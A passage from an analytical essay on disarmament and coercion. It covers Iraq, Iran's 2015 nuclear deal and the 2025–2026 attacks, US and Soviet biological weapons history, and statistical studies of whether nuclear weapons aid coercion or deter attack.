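Iraq had given up its weapons without gaining the safety that disarmament might have brought. Unlike South Africa, it could not later back up its account of disarming. Better proof would have deprived Bush of his main public argument for war, but it might not have saved Saddam, because Washington wanted him gone and fears about his future plans had some basis. Duelfer's team concluded that he meant to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran.

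The invasion also weakens the case for relying on chemical or biological weapons for protection, because American leaders attacked Iraq even though they believed it had them.

### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Iran probably decided to seek nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s, during its war with Iraq, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*. In 2002 Iranian dissidents revealed two hidden nuclear sites. The UN Security Council demanded in 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, and imposed sanctions when it did not. Between 2011 and 2015 Iran's economy shrank by a fifth.

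In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It accepted these limits:

- It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, which is enough for power stations. Weapons usually need about 90 percent.
- It would cut its stockpile of enriched uranium by 98 percent, to 300 kilograms, for fifteen years.
- It would run two-thirds fewer centrifuges for ten years.
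- It would give inspectors access to suspicious sites within 24 days.

In return Iran received sanctions relief worth nearly $100 billion, which the other parties could withdraw at once if inspectors confirmed a violation.

Under the agreement, inspectors could check whether Iran was complying, which addressed the problem that Iraq had been unable to overcome. They repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but Iran had no comparable way to hold the United States to its commitments. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew and reimposed sanctions, and Iran's oil exports fell by more than half. He withdrew partly because the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad, an example of the overlapping demands that Pauly warns of.

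Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. It dropped the remaining ones in January 2020, after the United States killed General Qasem Soleimani, who commanded Iran's operations abroad. In April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz enrichment plant that it blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, a level at which most of the work needed to reach weapons grade is done. In June 2025, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026), inspectors estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium. With further enrichment, it would have been enough for about ten bombs, but this latent capability did not deter an attack.

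### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

By the time Israel attacked, Iran had lost much of its other protection. In 2024 Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah, Iran's most powerful ally in Lebanon, and bombed Iranian air defences and missile factories. Syria's government, another ally, fell that December. Trump opened nuclear talks with Iran in 2025, which Israel opposed. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in twenty years, and Israel attacked the next day.

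| | June 2025 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 21 June | Israel and the United States attacked together on 28 February |
| Stated aims | Israel wanted to end a threat to its survival; the United States wanted to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium | Destroy Iran's missiles and navy, keep it from getting a nuclear weapon and cut its support for armed groups; Trump also urged Iranians to overthrow their government |
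| Results | The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, but the IAEA put the delay at only months | The attackers killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him and the government survived |
| Ceasefire | 23 June | 7 April, followed by further exchanges of fire |

The United States and Iran were negotiating again before the 2026 attack. Iran had promised in February never to have a nuclear weapon (Davenport 2026, *Trump Seeks Deal With Iran to End War*), but it refused the US demand to stop enriching uranium altogether. Israel described its strikes as "preventive", according to Republic World's *How the 108-Days of US-Israel-Iran War Unfolded*.

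Iran hit back at American bases, Israel and the Gulf states, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil and gas passes. The closure hurt the world economy and gave Iran bargaining power, but the prospect of it had not prevented the attack on Iran. A human rights group documented 1,701 civilian deaths in Iran, and 13 American service members died.

The United States and Iran signed an interim agreement in June 2026. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The truce broke down two weeks later, after the United States accused Iran of drone attacks on ships, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*.

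By late November 2026 there was neither full-scale war nor a settlement. The United States was still blockading Iranian ports, and Iran would not reopen the strait without major concessions. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said on 11 November that the country would not send "a single atom" of its enriched uranium abroad. Ten days later Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that disagreement over the stockpile had stalled the talks.

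Nobody outside Iran knows how much of that uranium survived. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Iran also hasn't let them into another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which it declared that year. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

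Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while Trump is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. The worry is reasonable, because an attacker could use a list of nuclear sites to choose targets, as some scholars have said about the demands on Iraq. But Iran is now in much the same position as Iraq was, because if it has stopped working towards a bomb, it has no way to show it.

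### Did Iran stop too soon or go too far?

One reading is that Israel and the United States attacked Iran because it had stopped short of a bomb. On this view, Iran should have built weapons, as North Korea did, instead of spending four years making nearly weapons-grade uranium. The opposite reading is that they attacked because Iran was so close to having a bomb. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu took this view when he said the 2026 war had saved Israel from "nuclear annihilation" (Dawn, *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes*, 2026).

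Iran had never had a bomb, so the lack of one cannot explain the timing. It was much further from a bomb in 2016 and 2017, when it was keeping to the agreement, and neither country bombed it then. This is evidence against the idea that restraint itself invites attack, although restraint did not stop Trump from reimposing sanctions.

Iran's nearness to a bomb is a more plausible reason for Israel's attack in June 2025. Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium had been growing, and the IAEA had just found the country in breach of its safeguards obligations. But Iran had been enriching to 60 percent since 2021. It had lost its air defences and allies more recently, which made an attack much less risky for Israel.

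Iran's nearness to a bomb does not explain the attack of February 2026 well. Its known enrichment plants were in ruins, so it was probably further from a bomb than it had been eight months earlier, although the missing uranium was a real worry. Mass protests had also shaken the government, and the attackers' aims now went well beyond the nuclear programme. In 2025 the programme was probably the motive for attacking and Iran's weakness the opportunity, but weakness seems to have mattered more in 2026.

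A finished nuclear arsenal would probably have deterred an attempt to overthrow Iran's government, but Iran might not have been able to build one. Inspectors were visiting its main enrichment plants until June 2025, so trying to make weapons-grade uranium there would have risked an earlier attack. Hidden plants might have avoided this risk, but Israel had repeatedly found and sabotaged Iranian nuclear work.

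Israeli, Iranian and American records could help settle the matter. Israeli records might show whether leaders chose June 2025 because of new intelligence about work on a weapon, which would mean Iran's nearness to one was decisive, or mainly because Iran's air defences were down, which would mean its weakness mattered more. Iranian records might show whether Khamenei had ordered a bomb or had decided to stay just below the threshold. American records might show whether the United States would have called off the 2026 attack if Iran had given up its 60 percent uranium but kept some low-level enrichment. A future agreement could also provide a test. If Iran gave up the stockpile under inspection and its enemies still attacked, it would be hard to argue that the stockpile had been their main concern.

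### How others have read the attacks

Governments mostly judged the attacks according to their existing loyalties. In June 2025 the G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and said that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon. Russian President Vladimir Putin called the attack on Iran unprovoked aggression. It is hard to tell from these statements whether other governments now see more danger in having a nuclear programme or in lacking a bomb.

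Several analysts had the 1981 raid on Osirak in mind when they wrote about attacking Iran. Six months before the 2025 attack, Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme*, called the raid a warning about the risks of miscalculation. Days after the attack began, the Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney (2025), in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, suggested that the attack might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable.

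Braut-Hegghammer had argued more specifically in 2011, in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A state at an early stage may decide that rebuilding would cost too much, but one that can already make its own nuclear material can recover faster and has more invested in the programme, so an attack may push it towards a bomb. She gave Iran as an example, though she noted that its leaders did not seem to have agreed on building one. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors or export its uranium is consistent with her warning, but Iran could also be keeping the uranium to bargain with.

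## The United States and biological weapons: one side stopped, the other did not

In November 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. Two years later Soviet leaders secretly approved a huge expansion of their own programme, which they kept going for about twenty years in breach of a treaty they had signed. If one side's restraint gives the other a means of coercion, the Soviet Union should have gained one here.

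### Why the Americans stopped

The United States set up its biological weapons programme in 1943. By the 1960s the main laboratory, Fort Detrick in Maryland, had a 10,000-gallon vessel for making anthrax spores. To find out how germs would spread in a city, researchers dropped light bulbs full of simulated agents in the New York subway. They also infected hundreds of volunteers with tularemia, or rabbit fever, to measure the dose that would make a person ill. The programme had only just "reached fruition" after 25 years when President Nixon ended it, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. But the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that Fort Detrick had great trouble getting any of the armed services to want its weapons.

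The Vietnam War had drawn public criticism to the programme. In April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review, as Wampler (2001) recounts in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. The president's science advisers recommended renouncing germ weapons and destroying the stocks.

The main military argument was that nuclear weapons were already enough to deter a germ attack. That same April, in testimony published as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, Meselson told a Senate committee that germs take days to make anyone ill and do no damage to missiles. A country under germ attack could therefore still destroy the attacker. Nixon seems to have reasoned similarly. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying that the United States would never use germs, and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

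Germs were also unreliable. In theory a single aircraft could infect many thousands of square miles, but the result depended on the weather, how long the organisms survived in the air and how well people resisted them. Meselson told the senators that nobody could say whether an anthrax bomb would work.

When Meselson visited Fort Detrick in 1963, a colonel told him that the army made anthrax because it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason to stop. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had nothing to gain from inventing a cheap substitute. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American work had already helped the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the wartime American programme, and apparently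 from technical reports that the Pentagon had carelessly published.

Nixon announced his decision on 25 November 1969. The classified version, the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), shows how much of the capability he kept.

| Capability | Decision |
|---|---|
| Germ weapons, whether lethal or incapacitating | Renounced. The army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. |
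| Toxins (poisons that living things make) | Left open at first, then renounced in February 1970. |
| Research on defence against germs | Kept, including any study of offensive uses that defence required. |
| Lethal chemical weapons | Kept for deterrence and retaliation, with a promise not to use them first. |
| Tear gas and herbicides, both in use in Vietnam | Kept. |

The defensive research also shortened the time the country would need to recover the capability, because it still had people who understood the germs. Nixon's written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) promised that the decision would not leave the country open to surprise by an enemy who ignored such restraints, and that American intelligence would monitor other countries' programmes.

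### A treaty without inspectors

Until then governments had negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, Nixon supported it, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons.

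The convention has no inspection system and does not ban research. Leitenberg writes that the British draft banned research and provided for on-site verification, and that the Americans and Soviets removed both provisions, though accounts differ about the verification. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nixon privately dismissed the treaty as meaningless.

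In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring. The Bush administration doubted that anyone could verify compliance and worried about exposing defensive research and business secrets. Meselson thinks the drug industry's lobbyists had misjudged their own members. The head of the drug company Merck told Meselson he would have welcomed visits to its factories, but by then the talks had collapsed.

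Even an unverified treaty may restrain some governments. A Soviet negotiator told Meselson that committees usually decide whether to violate a treaty, and that somebody from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out. The Soviet programme avoided this safeguard because very few officials were cleared to know about it.

### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union had been working on germ weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was stagnating. Under Stalin and Khrushchev the state had suppressed genetics, and most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology. Many generals thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons unnecessary. One scientist from the programme later said the military had considered closing it.

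*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) credits two men with reviving the Soviet programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for genetic engineering and reportedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing programme and had to defend it against sceptics in the defence ministry. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved the programme's expansion at the end of 1971.

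The new Soviet programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. It employed 65,000 people, according to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history. At least seven or eight factories were ready to start making germs if a major war seemed likely, and they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year. The programme's agents included anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. Scientists made anthrax that resisted several antibiotics and altered the plague bacterium so that standard tests missed it until the disease was advanced, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

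Soviet delivery systems lagged behind Soviet biological research. The military had spray tanks and bomblets for medium bombers, which could reach Europe and China but no part of the continental United States except Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that it also had germ warheads for intercontinental missiles. In 1990 the stockpile still consisted of older, genetically unmodified strains.

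American intelligence did not monitor the Soviet programme as well as Nixon had promised. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main institutes, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, a former first deputy chief of Biopreparat, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed that the programme had been massive.

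### Did Moscow believe the Americans had stopped?

Many people in the Soviet programme apparently did not believe that the United States had given up biological weapons. Every former Soviet weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked about it had attended KGB briefings on a continuing American programme, though some found the briefings crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviets usually suspected that the Pentagon had moved the work to universities and private companies, which a tour of the old buildings could not disprove. Iraq later had similar trouble proving that its weapons were gone.

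American agencies made the problem worse. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed false information about chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive germ programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. By then the Soviet debate about expansion was well under way.

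It is unclear how much the deception mattered. In their joint history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas say it may have led to the great expansion of Soviet anthrax work. But Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both judgements could be right if the false reports influenced what the programme made but not whether it went ahead. The known Central Committee papers, which date from 1986 onwards, do not mention the deception.

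It probably suited some Soviet officials to doubt that the United States had ended its programme. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from their own raw reports that it had. Soviet spies never found a site where the programme might have continued. But military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for the weapons they wanted. Moscow did gain some grounds for suspicion in 1975, when a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had defied Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. This could have hardened Soviet attitudes, but it came too late to explain a decision made in 1971.

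American restraint did not prevent the Soviet expansion, but it probably did not cause it either. A secret Soviet decree of August 1967 had already called for preparations to match the American programme. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov argued that the United States was about to use genetic engineering for weapons, which would have been easier to argue if Fort Detrick had still been producing them. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have encouraged the Soviet officials who thought germ weapons were useless. However, American withdrawal also increased the advantage of cheating, since a side that cheated would have a weapon its enemies neither had nor expected.

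### Did the gap give Moscow any leverage?

No evidence has emerged that the Soviet Union used its germ weapons to demand anything from the United States. The most serious allegation that it exploited its advantage came in 1981, when Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused Moscow of supplying toxins for use in Laos and Cambodia. Meselson and other scientists concluded that the "yellow rain" witnesses described was bee droppings. Even if Haig was right, Washington faced no demand, and the victims were villagers and guerrillas in countries that could not retaliate.

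Secrecy partly explains this, because a threat works only if the target knows about it, and after 1972 Moscow could not reveal its germ weapons without admitting that it had broken the treaty. In 1938, by contrast, Marshal Kliment Voroshilov had openly declared that the country was fully prepared to use gas and germs against any aggressor that used them first. Zilinskas notes that hiding the later programme meant giving up its value as a deterrent. A country that led in frontier AI would not face this constraint, because it could display and sell the technology.

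American nuclear forces help explain why the Soviet Union did not use its biological weapons to coerce the United States. If Moscow had announced its arsenal and made a demand, Washington could have threatened to treat a biological attack like a nuclear one. Soviet leaders would have had to take that threat seriously because their biological weapons could not stop American missiles. An American stock of biological weapons would have added little to the threat.

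Senator Stuart Symington pointed out a weakness in this substitute protection to Meselson in 1969. An enemy might spread disease secretly, perhaps among crops, and leave the victim arguing about who had done it. Meselson agreed that smaller attacks of this kind were realistic. Nuclear retaliation is a poor answer to an outbreak that might be natural. But the germ weapons Nixon gave up would have had the same weakness, because a government cannot retaliate with any weapon until it knows whom to blame.

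Once Pasechnik had talked, the Soviet Union was the one under pressure. American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992 under American pressure and promised to shut it down, but left the same military officials in charge. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories, then dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders. Cheating had brought Moscow no concessions, but it was hard to punish or reverse.

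The United States was more exposed to the Soviet weapons in war than in bargaining. Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former Soviet scientists how the military planned to use the germs. None had clearance to see the war plans, but their military colleagues had talked about spreading disease among survivors of a nuclear war, and many thought the main target was China. NATO countries were badly prepared for such an attack. Nixon had kept the right to develop vaccines, but American researchers could not prepare for engineered strains they did not know about. The United States avoided that danger because the superpowers never fought, which was partly luck and had little to do with its renunciation.

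The United States lost little protection against coercion by giving up germ weapons, because it still had its nuclear arsenal. A country without nuclear weapons would have lost more. When a senator asked whether germ weapons might protect such a country by giving it some means of retaliation, Meselson said yes.

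## What statistical studies of coercion find

People remember Ukraine, Libya and Iraq because foreign forces attacked them, so these cases may be a poor guide to what usually happens. Political scientists have therefore compiled long lists of threats, crises and disputes to see what difference nuclear weapons make on average. Their answers conflict, largely because they count different things.

### Demands by nuclear-armed states

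In *Standoffs* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, in which a state or group of states demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Counting every threatener and target separately gives 242 pairs, and the threatener had nuclear weapons in about fifty. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the threatener did not have to use force.

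Threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time, and threats from other states 32 percent. When the threatener had nuclear weapons and the target did not, the rate was 16 percent. The two researchers used a statistical model to control for conventional strength, past conflict, the stakes and shows of force. Nuclear-armed states still did worse, at 29 percent against 41, but the gap could have been due to chance. They therefore conclude that nuclear weapons don't help threats succeed, but not that they make threats less likely to succeed. The result held when they counted warheads instead of possession, and when they relaxed the definition of success to include partial compliance and cases with fighting that killed fewer than 100 people on the target's side.

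They explain this by the difference between deterrence and compellence. A state that makes a demand usually wants something specific, such as territory or the release of hostages, which a nuclear weapon cannot seize and might destroy. Using one would also bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies, which a state might accept in order to survive but hardly for anything less. Survival is sometimes at stake for states defending themselves but rarely for states making demands, and it was not at stake for the threatener in any of the 41 failed nuclear threats on their list. American nuclear weapons could not free the diplomats held in Tehran in 1979 or find Osama bin Laden in 2001, and Iran and the Taliban both refused American demands.

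If this is right, a state without nuclear weapons has less to fear from nuclear blackmail than the protective argument assumes. But a state that refuses a demand may still be attacked. The United States invaded Panama in 1989, drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, bombed Serbia in 1999 and attacked Afghanistan in 2001, each time after the target had refused its demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann count all four as failed threats. That is correct in a study of coercion, but a government deciding whether to disarm also has to consider the attack that may follow a refusal.

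The sample is also small, with only ten successful nuclear threats from seven crises. Six of the failures were South African demands that neighbouring countries stop helping the ANC. South Africa was hiding its bombs at the time, so these cases are weak evidence of what a known arsenal can do. But leaving them out raises the nuclear success rate to only 22 percent, still below the rate for other states.

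### Who wins crises

An earlier version of this research appeared in January 2013, in the same issue of *International Organization* as a paper with contrary findings. In that paper, *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig (2013) studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He treated such a crisis as a contest over which side would run the greater risk of nuclear war. In his account, the side with more warheads expects to suffer less if war comes, so it can take more risk. His data covered 26 pairs of opponents, each entered once from each side. The side with more warheads won more often, even after he allowed for conventional forces and for how states got into nuclear crises.

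Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reran the analysis in *Survivability not Superiority* and found weaker evidence that warhead numbers matter. In the original calculation, a link this strong would have appeared by chance about 0.3 percent of the time if warhead numbers made no difference. The two entries for each pair of opponents are not independent, because only one side can win, so the calculation has to group them. A coding mistake had sorted the entries into 17 groups instead of 26. Correcting it raised the figure to about 4 percent, and a better adjustment for small samples raised it to 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance.

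The link was more consistent for an arsenal's ability to survive a first strike and hit back. Higgins and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises. If they are right about survivability, though, a nuclear state could give up many of its warheads without weakening its position, as long as the rest were hard to destroy.

Kroenig's data contain little evidence about what happens to a state without nuclear weapons. The one clear example is France in 1961, which Higgins and colleagues think he should have left out. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal (2009) provide more relevant evidence in *Winning with the Bomb*. They studied crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail over states without nuclear weapons. These crises also tended to be shorter than crises between two non-nuclear states.

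| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 242 pairs of threatener and target, 1918–2001 | The target meets every demand without a fight | Nuclear states do no better than others | Only ten nuclear successes |
| Kroenig | 26 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises, 1946–2001 | Winning the crisis; a compromise counts as failure | The side with more warheads wins more often | Few cases, and the result weakens after corrections |
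| Beardsley and Asal | International crises, 1945–2000 | Prevailing in the crisis, by threats or by force | Nuclear states do better against states without nuclear weapons | Most of the crises involved no coercive threat |

The 1991 Gulf War shows how the definitions differ. Many studies that use crisis data count it as an American victory because an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only the failed threat before the war.

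They also object that about 85 percent of the cases in the International Crisis Behavior data, which both of the other studies use, contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for instance, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The data record this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had not threatened the Soviet Union and the Soviet Union had conceded nothing.

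The crisis studies address the more useful question for a state thinking of disarming, because losing a province by force is no better than handing it over. But in these studies it is harder to separate the effect of nuclear weapons from the general strength of the countries that own them. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that findings also disagree because nuclear crises follow several different logics, so the average depends on which crises a researcher includes.

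### The threats that never happen

Lists of threats and crises share a deeper problem, which statisticians call a selection effect. Whatever puts a case on the list may also affect how it turns out. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes general deterrence, which keeps a challenge from arising, from immediate deterrence, which makes a challenger back down once a crisis has begun. By the time a crisis breaks out, general deterrence has already failed, so these lists leave out states that nobody dares to threaten.

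An invented example shows how misleading this can be. In it, 200 states each have one rival that wants something from them, and half of the states have nuclear weapons. Each half faces ten determined rivals, who make a threat whether or not the state has nuclear weapons, forty opportunists, who threaten only states without them, and fifty rivals who never threaten anyone. Determined rivals get their way 50 percent of the time against states without nuclear weapons and 40 percent against states with them. Opportunists succeed 25 percent of the time.

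| | 100 states without nuclear weapons | 100 states with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Threats made | 50 | 10 |
| Threats that succeed | 15 | 4 |
| Success rate among recorded threats | 30% | 40% |
| Share of all states successfully coerced | 15% | 4% |

The nuclear weapons cut the number of coerced states from 15 to 4, mainly by preventing 40 threats. Because the list of 60 threats omits those 40, a researcher who had only the list would find that nuclear-armed states gave in more often when threatened, and might decide that the weapons were useless or harmful.

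In Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists, nuclear-armed states threatened other nuclear-armed states only seven times, and three of those threats succeeded. They made 44 threats against states without nuclear weapons, and seven succeeded. The success rate was probably higher against nuclear-armed states because states seldom threaten them without a strong bargaining position, rather than because nuclear weapons make a state easier to coerce. Seven cases are too few to prove much, however.

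Selection could also hide successful nuclear coercion. A weak country may give its nuclear-armed neighbour what it wants before anyone makes a threat, leaving only stubborn targets in the record of threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann reasoned that if nuclear states picked harder fights, their demands should have concerned higher stakes. But 51 percent of those demands involved territory or a country's leadership, compared with 72 percent for other states. A model that jointly estimated whether a threat would occur and whether it would work gave the same overall result. These checks weaken the objection but don't rule it out, because nobody has a list of the concessions states made quietly. Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge that a definitive test would require assigning nuclear weapons at random.

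### Are nuclear states attacked less often?

Researchers can reduce the problem by recording pairs of states year by year, including the years in which nothing happened, and seeing which pairs end up in conflict. An early result of this kind implied that two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2013) tried to reproduce it in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing accepted scientific results* and traced the figure to a computational error.

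In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight a war with each other. Pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons had more low-level conflict, but no more wars. They think this is because states take on wider interests once they have nuclear weapons, which draws them into more disputes.

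*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) disputes that finding. Bell and Miller included every possible pair of states, though many pairs have nothing to fight about, and pooled them as if they were otherwise alike. With methods that account for differences between pairs, the evidence that nuclear weapons make their owners more aggressive became much weaker. Other states were still less likely to start military disputes with nuclear-armed ones.

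States tend to seek nuclear weapons because they are already in danger, which can make it look as though the weapons cause conflict. Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, tried to correct for this by estimating what leads states to acquire the weapons, then using that estimate to isolate the weapons' own effect. They found that nuclear weapons raised a state's diplomatic standing but did little to change whether it fought. Later researchers who reran their data got the same result for diplomatic standing. Any factor the first estimate misses can still distort the results if it leads a state both to build a bomb and to fight.

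Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, found that nuclear weapons had little effect on the number of crises, but that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in using violence. That fits the war in Ukraine, where Russia's arsenal did not prevent Ukrainian attacks but did help to keep NATO out. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict, which earlier studies had mostly overlooked.

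Together, these studies indicate that nuclear weapons probably protect their owners from serious attack. The benefit is much smaller than the early estimate implied, and it does not apply to every kind of dispute.

### How often states attack nuclear programmes

The studies agree more about the period before a state has nuclear weapons. Beardsley and Asal found that states with nuclear weapons programmes had more crises. Sobek, Foster and Robison likewise found that the risk of conflict rose as a state came closer to acquiring nuclear weapons. Neither result proves that programmes cause crises or conflict, since states in dangerous regions are the most likely to start programmes.

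Direct attacks on nuclear sites are rare, but how rare depends on the definition. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks between 1941 and 2012 on the nuclear facilities or materials of states without nuclear weapons. Many of these attacks, such as Iraq's repeated raids on the Iranian power station at Bushehr in the 1980s, were part of a war already under way. Braut-Hegghammer, in her paper for the Belfer Center, counts only three attacks up to 2011 that singled out a nuclear programme: the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in Norway during the Second World War, and Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

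*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) counts only the two Israeli strikes as peacetime attacks. It leaves out the American missile strike on an Iraqi enrichment plant in January 1993, presumably because Fuhrmann and Kreps regard the conflict with Iraq as unfinished.

Fuhrmann and Kreps's dataset also includes cases in which states seriously considered an attack but held back. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States for help in attacking a South African nuclear plant. A history of violence between two states was one of the best predictors that one would attack the other's nuclear programme or seriously consider doing so. Other researchers reran the data and got the same estimate.

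In 2012 they applied this finding to Iran. They thought Israel or the United States was less likely to attack than news reports suggested, partly because neither had a history of open war with Iran. Their forecast eventually proved wrong when Israel attacked in 2025, but the attack partly fits the finding, because Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes for the first time in 2024. The two researchers also doubted that an attack would do lasting damage to such a dispersed programme, and the IAEA's estimate that the 2025 strikes delayed it by only months supports their doubt.

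These counts give a rough estimate of the yearly risk of attack for a state that tries to build a bomb. If there have been twenty serious programmes lasting ten years each, which is a guess because scholars disagree about which ones were serious, two peacetime strikes in 200 programme-years is a risk of 1 percent a year. Including the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 raises it to 2 percent. For a ten-year programme, the illustrative model of building and restraint favours restraint only when the yearly risk is above 4 percent for a state without an ally, or above 2 percent for a state with one. The average risk of attack is therefore too low to explain why most states have never tried to build a bomb.

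But the average risk is a poor guide for any particular state. All four attacks hit Iraq, Syria or Iran, so the risk was several times higher for an enemy of Israel and very low for Argentina and Brazil. The count is also subject to the same selection effect as the lists of threats, because states that expected to be bombed may never have started a nuclear program.

### Bargaining with the means to build a bomb

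A state can also stop partway to a nuclear bomb and bargain with its latent capability. Tristan Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, argues that a state's bargaining power peaks when it first becomes able to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from spent fuel. These are the hardest steps towards a bomb, so from then on its threat to build one is believable.

The state also has to convince others that it will stop its programme if they meet its demands. This reverses the usual roles in the assurance dilemma, because the weaker side makes the threat and has to promise restraint. As the programme grows, that promise becomes harder to believe and harder to prove, because there is more to freeze or inspect and more people have a stake in continuing. Volpe argues that beyond the early peak, further progress strengthens the threat but makes a bargain harder to reach.

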